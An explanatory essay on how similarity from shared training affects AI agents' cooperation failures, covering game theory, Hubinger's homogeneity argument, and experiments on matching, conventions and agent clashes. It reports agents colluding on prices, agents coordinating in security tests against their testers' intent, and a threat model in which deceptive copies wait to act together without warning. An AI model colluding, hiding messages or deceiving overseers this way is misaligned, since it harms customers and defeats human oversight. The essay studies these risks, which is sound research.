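# How similarity from shared training changes which cooperation failures dominate among AI agents

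## Three ways agents fail to cooperate, and what shared training makes similar

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model, usually a large language model, chooses the actions needed to carry out a task, such as writing and running code, sending messages or making purchases. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose task it is. As people hand more work to agents, the agents deal with one another more often, and those that interact may well run on the same model. Few developers can afford to train a leading model, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) predicts that a small number of similar models will power many of the agents in use.

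Two running agents are copies if they use the same trained model, even if their instructions differ. They are close relatives if their models come from the same base model but were further trained in different ways. A model family includes all the models one developer builds from a common line of training, such as Anthropic's Claude models. Whether this similarity makes agents better or worse at cooperating with each other and with people depends on the kind of failure, since it could plausibly prevent some kinds and do nothing about others.

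### Four kinds of failure

Game theory describes a situation like this with a table of payoffs. One agent chooses the row and the other the column. The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff, and the second is the column agent's.

Suppose two automated vehicles meet on an unmarked road, and each must keep left or keep right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
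| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same outcome but choose actions that don't fit together. For example, two agents may be equally happy with "left" or "right" as a convention, but if each tosses a coin to choose, they fail half the time. Communication prevents most of these failures. If one agent announces "left", it has no reason to lie, and the other has no reason to choose differently. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect the problem to persist mainly where agents must decide in a split second or where communication requires too many resources.

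By their definition, two agents want "the same outcome" only if their preferences are identical, as when two players on one team win a prize together or not at all. Two agents who each want a prize that only one can win don't qualify, because their preferences are only symmetric.

The prisoner's dilemma is less friendly.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

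Defecting means taking an individual gain that leaves everyone worse off when all do the same. An agent that defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore better for each agent whatever the other does, but two agents that both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2. A promise to cooperate doesn't help much by itself, because an agent still does better by breaking it.

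Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an example with these payoffs. Two charitable funds have $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units, and gets nothing from clean streets in the other town. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units; if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If only one cleans its streets, that fund gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. Subtracting 20,000 from each payoff and dividing by 10,000 gives the table above, without changing which choice is better. Neither fund is malicious or even especially selfish, but both end up cleaning streets when they would both be happier if they had both given to the climate.

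In the last game, two agents must exchange data and need a common file format. The row agent's principal already uses format X, and the column agent's principal uses format Y.

| | Format X | Format Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Format X** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Format Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both agents prefer either format to none, and once they have settled on one, neither gains by switching alone. In that respect the game resembles the choice between left and right, but here each agent has a reason to announce its own format and hold out. This is a distributional dispute, in which both agents prefer a deal to no deal but disagree about which deal.

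Holding out is riskier when neither side knows how badly the other needs an agreement. An agent that demands more gets more if the other side accepts, but it is also more likely to be refused, and sometimes the two agents' demands are incompatible and they reach no deal. Hammond and colleagues point out that such breakdowns come from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable models will not necessarily avoid them.

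Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group or defeats the purpose of keeping the agents independent. The prisoner's dilemma table also describes collusion if the two agents set prices for rival shops, where cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting. Two each is still the best the pair can do together, but customers pay for it with higher prices. In a simulated market in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

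Collusion can occur without a market or a victim who loses money. Some safety methods have one AI system check another or argue against it, and these work only as long as the two do not cooperate. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) uses "collusion" to describe agents that coordinated during security tests in which their developers and testers meant them to work independently.

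### Where the four fall in an existing classification

Researchers in this area most often start from Hammond and colleagues' classification, which sorts failures into three types by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination covers failures between agents with the same objectives, conflict covers failures between agents whose objectives differ but overlap, and collusion covers cooperation where people wanted competition.

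Defection and distributional disputes are both classified as conflict. Defection appears as the "social dilemma", with examples such as an overfished lake, or an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. Distributional disputes appear twice, as inconsistent demands on a shared resource and as failed bargaining.

The formal definition of conflict is any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. Mutual defection is conflict because each agent gets 1 when both could get 2 by cooperating. Failing to agree on a file format is also conflict. But the definition excludes some unpleasant outcomes. When an agent defects against a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0, and this outcome is on the frontier because any other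 would leave the defector with less. A settlement that gives the same side its preferred format every time is also on the frontier, so it doesn't count as conflict, even though the principal who always has to convert the files may reasonably complain.

A discussion of similar agents needs to separate these two kinds of failure, though one heading for both is fine for many other purposes. If an agent expects its partner to decide as it does, that expectation bears directly on whether to defect, but much less obviously on who should get the better terms in a deal.

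The classification also includes similarity between agents, as a risk factor rather than a type of failure. Agents built on similar models share biases, weaknesses and security holes, which means many of them can fail at once. These correlated failures can happen even if the agents never communicate or encounter each other.

### What two agents can have in common

Calling two agents "similar" doesn't specify how they are similar. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* gives the example of two AIs debating before an AI judge. One could count them as three different AIs, because training rewards each for different things. One could also count the two debaters as the same AI, because their situations look alike, or all three as the same AI, because they started from the same weights.

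The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model runs. Developers first train a base model to predict text from an enormous collection, then train it further with examples and rewards until it behaves like a useful assistant. Copies share all their weights, while close relatives share a base model but differ in their later training. According to the same essay, both kinds of similarity matter because models with a common training history are more likely to share the same hidden misalignment, and because similar internal concepts could make it easier for them to arrive at a common signal or hide messages in ordinary text.

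Further training can undo much of the coordination that a shared base model provides. Hammond and colleagues took GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and trained one version to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following American rules, and another to pull over to the left, which they gave as the Indian convention. Before this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. Afterwards, the two versions failed in 31 of 40, even though they had the same goal. The experiment was designed to produce a clash, so this rate doesn't measure how often models with a shared base clash in practice.

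Exact copies of a model can behave differently when their contexts differ. The context is everything the model is given when it acts: its instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and notes from earlier sessions. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, ran a simulated town of ten agents, all on one Grok model from xAI, each with its own written profile. One agent's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including physical confrontations. In a study of 26 runs, that agent committed 827 of the 917 simulated crimes (intimidation, theft, assault and arson). The other nine agents, which had the same weights, committed the remaining 90. This case is extreme because the profile practically ordered the behaviour, but it shows that we can't infer the same conduct from the same weights alone.

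Agents in similar contexts often act alike, sometimes down to arbitrary details. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time and asked them to build a game, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". One can measure this similarity without knowing how the models were made, by asking two agents the same question separately and recording how often their answers match. The probability of a match is their agreement rate. Unrelated models can also have a high agreement rate, because developers train on heavily overlapping text. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test agents did, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

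That leaves goals, which matter most in the games above and are the least safe to infer from the other similarities. Even nearly identical goals are not enough for cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality level from 0 to 7. Both value the quality of the service, which equals the lower of the two levels, but each also gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each receives 9. An agent that drops to 6 receives 10, so each has a reason to undercut the other. The same is true at every level above 0, until both choose 0 and receive 2. Adding more quality levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the agents' shared interest in quality, but the only equilibrium (the only pair of choices that neither agent would want to change alone) is still the worst possible service.

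Identically worded goals can also conflict outright if they contain a word like "me" or "my". Philosophers call such preferences indexical because they refer to whoever holds them. If two copies of a model each want to keep themselves running but only one can, they want different things. For this reason, *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, warns against assuming that all copies of a model form a single agent with a single set of aims. A model's weights also don't settle what it takes "itself" to be. According to *The Artificial Self*, a study of how AI systems model their own identity, the possibilities include the weights, a character, a single conversation, a model together with its tools and memory, a succession of models, and all running instances as a group. In its experiments, telling a model to adopt one of these identities could shift its behaviour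 as much as giving it a different goal.

More often, "my" refers to a principal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, after a short interview with each person about what they wanted. In one version of the market, every agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.5. One employee was selling an old folding bike and another wanted a bike. The seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they closed at $65 after the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference.

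These two agents had the same weights, and so the same base model and further training. They also bargained similarly, both seeking a compromise in the middle. One could describe both their goals as "get a good price for my principal", but every dollar on the price helped one principal at the other's expense. Their preferences were therefore symmetric but not identical, and their dispute, though very amicable, was distributional. A few lines of instructions were enough to put the two copies on opposite sides. Instructions had much less effect on how well a copy bargained. Employees who asked for aggressive haggling did not get significantly better prices, after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that the sellers among them had set.

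## The argument that similarity shifts the risk

The two copies in the bike sale reached a deal without much trouble. One argument about AI agents generalises from cases like this. It holds that shared training will prevent some of the four kinds of failure and leave the others in place. It has five steps:

1. Most agents that interact will be copies or close relatives of each other.
2. Similar agents tend to settle on the same conventions.
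3. Similar agents have a reason to cooperate in situations where other agents would defect.
4. So miscoordination and defection become rare among them.
5. The failures that remain are mainly distributional disputes with dissimilar agents, and collusion against people.

The vehicles on the unmarked road illustrate the second step. Two copies may both lean towards "right" because they learned the same habits in training, in which case they pass safely without communicating. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the third step. An agent that expects its partner to decide exactly as it does can ignore the two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. It then prefers to cooperate, because each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

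The fifth step needs the unlisted assumption that similarity does much less to prevent disputes and collusion than to prevent the other two failures. This is plausible for collusion, since whatever helps two copies cooperate on a task should also help them cooperate against a customer. It is less obvious for disputes. Two copies may each hold out for their own principal's file format and reach no deal, but they may also share an idea of a fair deal, as the two that split the difference over the bike seem to have done.

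The first and last steps are also in tension. If nearly all agents are alike, an agent will seldom meet a dissimilar one, so disputes between dissimilar agents will be rare. The conclusion is most plausible if most encounters are between similar agents and the few between dissimilar agents go badly quite often.

### Hubinger's post on homogeneity

Much of this argument goes back to a 2020 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger about AI takeoff, a hypothetical period in which AI systems come to far exceed human abilities. Other researchers were debating how fast a takeoff would be and whether progress would come in jumps. Hubinger was more interested in how similar the AI systems in use would be, and above all whether they would be equally aligned, meaning that they would pursue what people want to about the same degree. He called a takeoff with similar systems homogeneous. Such a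 takeoff could still be slow and gradual, with many organisations using AI.

He had five reasons to expect one. Training an advanced system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has trained one can cheaply run many copies, and will adapt them to new jobs rather than train a new system for each. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license that system than to build a rival. A government that refuses to depend on another country's AI may build its own, but a failed training run is so expensive that the cautious choice is to copy a method that has already worked. Developers will use the first system to help build its successors, or train it further to produce them, and either way its alignment will probably carry over. Smaller and more reckless groups will eventually be able to afford a system like the first one, but by then the best systems will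 be far ahead of anything these groups can build.

Hubinger inferred that AI systems would cooperate very easily, since they would have similar structures and perhaps nearly the same weights. He therefore thought it relatively unlikely that AIs would cause a catastrophe by failing to coordinate or reach a bargain. He made an exception for acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do.

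Hubinger also worried about how easily similar systems could cooperate. Suppose the first advanced system is deceptive, behaving well during training while pursuing some other goal, and its developers don't notice. If the other systems in use had different goals, this one might have to act before it was ready, because another deceptive system could act first or the developers could replace it. It might then fail, and people would learn of the danger while they could still respond. Copies with the same goal are under less pressure to act early. Their replacements would probably share that goal, so they can all wait until they are able to act together, and people might get no warning before an irreversible failure. Hubinger concluded that developers must align the first advanced system correctly when they build it, because they can't rely on correcting it later.

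Hubinger also expected AI systems to be similar and worried about joint misbehaviour, but he thought bargaining failures would be unlikely, along with coordination failures. His main reason, he explained when readers pressed him, was that aligned and misaligned systems would not exist at the same time, so people and the AIs on their side would never have to bargain with a misaligned one. In the five-step argument, bargaining failures are a large part of the remaining risk. That argument doesn't depend on alignment, but on conventions and on the special reason to cooperate with a partner that makes decisions the same way, which his post did not develop. Hubinger was also forecasting catastrophes involving very advanced AI, while the five-step argument covers ordinary failures among the agents people use now.

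### Similar in what respect?

One commenter on the post objected that it makes little sense to call AI systems homogeneous without saying in what respect. This commenter expected developers to use much the same algorithms but very different data in later training, because they would want systems for different tasks, and thought that alignment depended heavily on this later training. Another reader also expected similar learning algorithms but different trained models. A third asked why a competitor wouldn't skimp on alignment if it cost money and did little for everyday performance. That would result in a mixture of aligned and misaligned systems, which Hubinger had thought unlikely.

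Hubinger replied to the last of these that anyone building an AI system would want it aligned, and that copying an existing method would be the easiest and safest way to align it. He argued that later training matters only until a system is general enough to do every task its developers need. After that, further training merely directs the system to one of those tasks, which won't change whether it is really trying to do the tasks people give it or is pursuing something else. He was quite unsure, though, whether future systems would have goals as coherent as this argument requires.

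Even if he is right about alignment, his reply doesn't show that similar agents settle on the same conventions, which is the argument's second step. Hammond and colleagues' two versions of GPT-3.5 shared a goal and a base model but still failed to coordinate on which side to pull over to. Further training can change a model's conventions without changing its goals.

The commenter who had asked what was homogeneous also doubted that similarity was enough to make cooperation easy. If it were, humans should be very good at cooperating, since they are built very much alike, but they still have coordination and bargaining failures. Hubinger's reasons for expecting similar AI systems have rough counterparts in human history. Evolution took a very long time to produce humans, and each new person is a slightly modified copy of earlier ones. Parents try to make their children behave as they do, and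 people grow up in fairly similar environments. AI systems, by contrast, may be trained for tasks as different as predicting the shapes of proteins and writing text.

This reply is strong against a loose claim about "structural" similarity but weaker against a claim about copies, because two running copies of a model share every learned habit, which no two people do, not even identical twins. For copies, the commenter separately objected that even literally identical systems can come into conflict if they have indexical preferences.

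Hubinger accepted much of this. He expected AI systems to be much more alike than humans are, but he also expected them to have indexical preferences, at least insofar as they served users with such preferences. Bargaining between groups of people, each with its own AIs, could therefore still fail. He thought such bargaining much less dangerous than bargaining with a misaligned AI, partly because he doubted that humans would carry out extreme threats as readily.

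That concession covers nearly all the bargaining that agents do today. In Project Deal, every negotiation was between agents acting for different people, and the same is true whenever two assistants arrange a purchase, contract or meeting for their users. Hubinger can consistently say that disputes between such agents seldom end in catastrophe, but his post doesn't support the claim that these disputes will be rare.

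Another reader asked how similar weights would help agents with different goals. Similar agents might find it easier to verify things about each other, which would make their promises more credible. It would also make their threats more credible, giving them more reason to make threats. Similar agents also probably start with similar expectations and ideas of fairness, which should help them agree. But each principal may then adjust its own agent to bargain harder, and nobody knew how far apart those adjustments would push the agents. Similarity could also help with safeguards that work only if both sides use them, provided developers add the safeguards before the agents diverge.

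### Would people get a warning?

A commenter objected to Hubinger's worry about joint misbehaviour, arguing that deception would surely show up in small matters first. Humans deceive one another without waiting until they can take over the world, and the commenter saw no reason to expect AIs to differ unless their abilities jumped suddenly. A reader who sided with Hubinger compared the situation to a mutiny. Sailors who plan one keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined, so the captain may get no warning even though discontent grew gradually.

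Part of the disagreement was over what counts as a warning. Hubinger counted only obvious real-world harm by a deployed system, while the critic also counted discoveries in a laboratory. The critic gave a 90% probability to an incident on the scale of an AI embezzling a company's money, 60% to one that caused major damage and made huge news, and only 20% to a failed attempt to take over the world. These estimates assumed that progress was gradual and that AIs became able to do such damage deliberately before anyone had solved the problem. The low figure for a takeover attempt means that the critic did not much disagree with the mutiny comparison on that point. The coordination that Anderson reported from security tests in 2026 would count as a warning by the critic's standard, but by Hubinger's only if the agents were deployed and did real harm.

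The part of this dispute that matters for the five-step argument is whether people will discover small acts of collusion before large ones. If they do, they can count the small acts and respond. If similar agents can coordinate well enough to wait until a large act would succeed, the number of observed cases is a poor measure of the risk.

### How often similar agents meet

One reader supported Hubinger's expectation of similar systems by comparing AI with aircraft. There are many ways to build a flying machine, but almost all the planes in the First World War were cloth-covered biplanes, and in the Second they were metal-skinned monoplanes. Rivals end up with similar designs because inferior ones soon disappear. Others were less convinced, because fighter planes look much alike but vehicles in general don't, and AI might be as varied as vehicles. The Manhattan Project developed two very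 different atomic bombs at the same time because its leaders weren't sure which would work, and both did.

The comparison is a reasonable guide to how competitors build things, but it gives less reason to expect cooperation. British and German pilots flew fighters of similar design and still fought each other throughout the war.

Some research on neural networks also suggests that separate training runs produce more similar models as the models get larger. Suppose researchers train a model to predict a number, and repeat the training many times on different samples of data. The variance is the average squared distance between one trained model's prediction and the average prediction of all of them, so it measures how much the models disagree. Textbooks used to teach that variance grows as models get larger. In the 2020 paper *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural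 Networks*, Yang and colleagues found that it rises at first and then falls. In Adlam and Pennington's experiments from the same year, the variance remaining in large networks was around 0.001.

This is some evidence that two developers who use the same method will get similar models. But the networks were far simpler than today's agents, and the runs differed only in their random starting points and samples of data, while real developers also choose different data and rewards. Models whose average predictions differ only slightly could also still differ in their goals or in how they behave in rare situations.

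Figures on who uses which model are more direct evidence about the first step, the claim that most interacting agents are copies or close relatives. *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, published in December 2025 by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The three developers' combined share of 88% seems to support the claim.

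This concentration of spending is not enough by itself to make most encounters happen between agents from the same developer. If agents met at random, in proportion to spending, the chance that both came from Anthropic would be 0.40 × 0.40, or 16%. The chance would be about 7% for OpenAI and about 4% for Google. Together these come to roughly 28%, and the smaller developers could add at most about one and a half points, so more than two thirds of encounters would be between agents from different developers. The 28% also overstates how often two agents would share a base model, because a developer may sell several models built on different ones.

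Agents don't meet at random, and similarity is most common where their interests already agree. A company that divides a large job among many agents will often run them all on one model, as Anthropic did with the 30 agents it asked to build a game. The argument's first step is close to certain within such a team, but its members usually work for the same principal and so have little to dispute. An agent that buys from or negotiates with another company has no such reason to expect a copy of itself on the other side, so the figure for random encounters is probably a better guide there.

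### Similar behaviour from different developers

Models with no weights in common can still behave alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures were different.

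Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest and would mislead unrelated models, or people, in the same way. That explanation works less well for open-ended requests with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with settings that allow random variation. Nearly all the answers fell into two groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. They found similar repetition across a wide range of real users' open-ended requests, both within each model and between models from different developers.

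These results support the second step more than the first. If models from rival developers all use a river metaphor, they may also choose the same convention when nothing else settles the choice, which would make it matter less whether two agents are copies. But coordination often requires an exact match, not just the kind of similarity that makes two river metaphors dull to a reader. Two programs that expect slightly different file names won't work together.

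The results give much less support to the third step. Two models can make the same arithmetic mistakes without either having reason to believe that the other will cooperate if it does. To believe that, an agent needs grounds for thinking that the two will choose alike in the particular dilemma they face.

Similar behaviour also brings a danger that the fifth step leaves out. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues warned about both the concentration of AI providers and the uniformity of their models in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, a 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system. If many banks and funds rely on similar models, they may misjudge the same risk or sell the same assets at the same moment. This would be a correlated failure that involved neither a dispute nor collusion. The report is a warning about what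 could happen rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the fifth step's list of remaining failures is too short.

### A larger share of fewer failures

The claim that disputes and collusion will dominate is about their share of all failures, not how often they happen. For example, suppose that a large group of agents has 100 failures a year, and that similarity then prevents nine tenths of the miscoordinations and defections but has no effect on other failures. Disputes and collusion would make up a larger share of the failures without becoming more common.

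| Failure | Number before | Number after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | 50 | 5 | 50% | 18% |
| Defection | 30 | 3 | 30% | 11% |
| Distributional dispute | 15 | 15 | 15% | 54% |
| Collusion | 5 | 5 | 5% | 18% |
| Total | 100 | 28 | | |

The total number of failures falls by 72%, but the number of disputes stays the same, so their share of failures rises from 15% to 54%. Collusion's share more than triples, also with no additional cases. A reader who looked only at the last two columns might wrongly conclude that the agents had become more prone to disputes and collusion.

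Shares still help someone decide what to work on next. After the change, a method that prevents half of all miscoordinations avoids two or three cases a year, and one that prevents half of all disputes avoids seven or eight. But shares are a poor guide to how dangerous the agents are. If similarity also made collusion easier and the number of cases rose from 5 to 20, collusion would be the largest category, with 47% of failures, and unlike in the earlier example, its larger share would reflect an increase in cases.

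Counts can also mislead because they treat every failure as equally bad. If each collusion in the example cost a million dollars and every other failure cost a thousand, collusion would have caused almost all the harm even before similarity changed the failure rates. The number of interactions matters too. With ten times as many interactions at the lower failure rates, the agents would have 280 failures a year, including 50 miscoordinations, the same number as before the rates fell.

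The example also assumed a very large effect. Similarity can only prevent failures between similar agents, so it can remove nine tenths of miscoordinations only if at least nine tenths of them would have occurred between similar agents. Suppose failures are spread evenly over all encounters, and a fraction *s* of encounters are between similar agents. Even if similarity prevents every miscoordination and defection in those encounters, 100 − 80*s* failures remain, of which 15 are disputes. Disputes outnumber miscoordinations only if *s* is above 70%, and they make up more than half of all failures only if it is above 87.5%. With the 28% from the estimate of random meetings, disputes rise from 15% to 19% of failures, and miscoordination is still the most common failure, with 36 cases.

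## Shared conventions and the cost of acting alike

By the argument's second step, similar agents should share conventions, which helps when two copies must keep to the same side of a road. But some tasks go well only if the agents do different things. When two agents each choose a bug to fix from the same list, a shared habit makes them more likely to pick the same one.

### How agents match without talking

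Suppose two agents must each name a city, and they win a prize only if they name the same one. They may match out of habit, if both would have said "Paris" with no prize on offer. Economists call this primary salience. In secondary salience, an agent predicts the other's habit and answers "Tokyo" because it expects the other to say "Tokyo", whatever it would have said itself. In Schelling salience, named after Thomas Schelling, who wrote about such choices in 1960, an agent looks for the one option that stands out from the rest and assumes the other agent is looking for it too. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared people who simply answered questions with people who tried to match a partner. Those who tried to match did so more often, so habit alone did not explain their success.

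In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions of this kind. When they asked for any positive number, 37% of the answers were 7 and 6% were 1. When they offered a reward for matching another model, 79% of the answers were 1. It makes sense for 1 to stand out, because it is the smallest positive number. Models don't usually say 1, so neither habit nor a prediction of another model's habit can explain the change.

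Different options can stand out to models and people. When asked to match on a letter of the alphabet, the models split almost evenly between "e", the most common letter in English, and "a", the first one, while people mostly chose "a". For months, the models chose January about half the time, while people most often chose November. The people took part on 24 November, so many presumably picked the current month. Copies have an advantage here because an option that stands out to one should stand out to the other, at least if their contexts are similar.

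### The agreement rate as a payoff

The agreement rate turns this into a number. Suppose there are *n* possible answers. One agent gives answer *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the other gives it with probability *qᵢ*. They answer separately, so the chance that both give answer *i* is *pᵢqᵢ*, and the chance that they agree on anything is the sum over all the answers:

*A* = *p₁q₁* + *p₂q₂* + … + *pₙqₙ*

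This is the inner product of the two distributions. If a game gives each agent 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, each agent's expected payoff is *A*. If the game rewards differing instead, the expected payoff is 1 − *A*.

Two copies that each answer "Paris" 80% of the time and "Tokyo" 20% of the time will both say "Paris" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both say "Tokyo" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They agree with probability 0.68, so their expected score is 0.68 in the matching game and 0.32 in the differing game. If they always said "Paris", they would get 1 in the matching game and 0 in the differing game.

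Copies given the same prompt also face a limit in the differing game. Their agreement rate is the sum of the squares of their answer probabilities, which is smallest, at 1/*n*, when all *n* answers are equally likely. With two cities to choose from, the best they can do is toss a coin and differ half the time. Two unlike agents can differ every time if one always says "Paris" and the other always says "Tokyo".

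The ceiling matters much less when there are many options. An agent that picks at random from 100 cities will differ from its partner 99% of the time, whatever the partner does. In theory, then, differing should be much easier than matching in most open-ended tasks.

Two different models can't agree with each other more often than the average of the rates at which each agrees with its own copies. This follows from expanding the sum of the squares (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)², which can't be negative. Finding that mixed pairs agree less than copies on average would therefore be no discovery, but it would be useful to find out how much less.

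### Copies, different models and people

Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models 12 open questions, each calling for something like a colour, a disease, a flower or a character trait. Each question had three versions. One simply asked for an answer, another promised a reward only if a second language model gave the same answer, and the third promised a reward only if the two answers differed. Each model answered every version 50 times, giving 28,800 responses, each from a fresh conversation with no shared memory. The 301 human participants each saw one version and could earn a $1 bonus, while the models' reward existed only in the prompt.

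These were the average agreement rates:

| | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

When rewarded for making the same choice, copies of an AI agent did so more than twice as often as people. Even when rewarded for choosing differently, they made the same choice more than a quarter of the time, almost seven times as often as people.

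Much of the copies' success at matching was habit, since they agreed 58% of the time without a reward. The reward for matching probably had a larger effect than the rise from 58% to 72% suggests, because the two versions with a reward also told models to think thoroughly, while the version without one did not. When the researchers added that instruction to the version without a reward, for the 14 models still available, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%. Compared with that 45%, the reward for matching raised agreement by about 28 points, and the reward for differing lowered it by about 19.

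The models behind these averages also behaved very differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusted well, with copies agreeing 61% of the time by default, 85% when matching was rewarded and 12% when differing was rewarded. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, hardly adjusted and agreed with its copies at least 92% of the time in all three versions. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with its copies less often when matching was rewarded (79%) than when it wasn't (89%), perhaps because reasoning about the choice interfered with a very strong tendency to give the same answer.

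The most important comparison for the five-step argument is between copies of one model and pairs of different models. Sharing a model raised the success rate by 20 points when the agents had to match, from 52% to 72%, and lowered it by 19 points when they had to differ, from 92% to 73%. Because the two effects were almost the same size on these questions, copies would fail about as often as different models if half of all encounters called for matching and half for differing. Copies would fail less often only if matching were more common. Compared with people, copies do better, and would fail more often only if more than about 64% of encounters called for differing.

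Nobody knows how often agents in practice need to match and how often they need to differ, and twelve questions about cities and flowers are a poor guide. But the fourth step of the argument, that miscoordination becomes rare among similar agents, holds only if agents mostly have to match. A team of agents dividing up a job is closer to the opposite case, where they have to act differently, and copies are most common in such teams.

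### Why copies fail to differ

The models usually understood the task. In the version that rewarded different answers, most of their written reasoning was about finding an obscure answer. This was a sensible strategy, but the other agent often chose the same obscure answer. On the question about letters, a third of all the models' responses named the same letter, while the most popular letter among people got 7%.

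They didn't lack alternatives either. Most of the models could list close to 100 valid cities, athletes or foods on request.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and lowered it by only 2.0 points when differing was rewarded. The models' reasoning changed much more than their answers did. When they had to differ, they talked more about randomising, and when they had to match, they talked more about options that stand out. So copies mostly match because they have the same habits.

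Ballestero and colleagues also tried to make the copies less alike by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects each word a model writes. At the highest temperature each model allowed, copies agreed less often in all three versions, which made them better at differing but worse at matching. The lowest temperature had the opposite effect. Even at these extremes, people were still better at differing and models at matching.

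Another way is to assign personas. The researchers gave each model 50 of them, based on the age, sex, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants. This moved copies closer to the human results, but people were still better at differing. Among pairs drawn from all the models, personas didn't help with differing and made matching worse.

Most of these models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may do better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in games with two to ten options, telling each model only that the other player was running the same model. A score of 0 meant doing as well as the game's equilibrium for players who choose independently, 1 meant the best joint outcome, and −1 the worst. In games that called for the two players to choose different actions, several small open-weight models scored below −0.5. With two equally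 good options, that would mean choosing differently less than a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if both tossed coins. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of two frontier models in the test, scored at least 0.86.

That result is too good for two copies with identical prompts, which can't choose differently more often than they would by picking at random. The frontier models must have found some difference between the two copies' situations. Most likely, the experiment assigned them the roles of Player 1 and Player 2, so each could work out a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". If so, capable copies can avoid clashing as long as they have some way to tell themselves apart, which the questions about cities and letters didn't give them.

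Coordination was harder in larger groups. When Sinishaw and colleagues put four to six copies of a model into two teams, most open-weight models did worse than the equilibrium, even in a game that rewarded the teams for acting alike. They left frontier models out of these games because of the cost, so it is still unknown whether the newest models can coordinate in a group without communicating.

### Clashes in shared work

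Eighteen of Anthropic's 30 agents failed to choose distinct names for their code branches, all using "mvp-game-loop". A branch is a separate line of changes in a shared repository, so agents doing separate work need different branch names. Two agents drawn at random from the 30 would have had the same name at least 35% of the time, even though the number of possible names is practically unlimited.

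In a writing workshop where Anthropic's agents could choose any subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. They chose the same projects even though they could talk to one another, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

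A repeated story title does little damage. In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million of these requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

This case is partly one of defection, although Anthropic presents it as a failure of conformity. The agents all arrived at the same tactic, but each was also trying to get its own jobs through, and asking more often is a way to get ahead of the others. A group of dissimilar agents with the same incentive might have flooded the system too, and without such a group for comparison, we can't tell how much of the congestion was due to similarity. The same set of experiments also produced other kinds of conformity failure. Sellers matched one another's prices, and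 agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all defected at the same moment.

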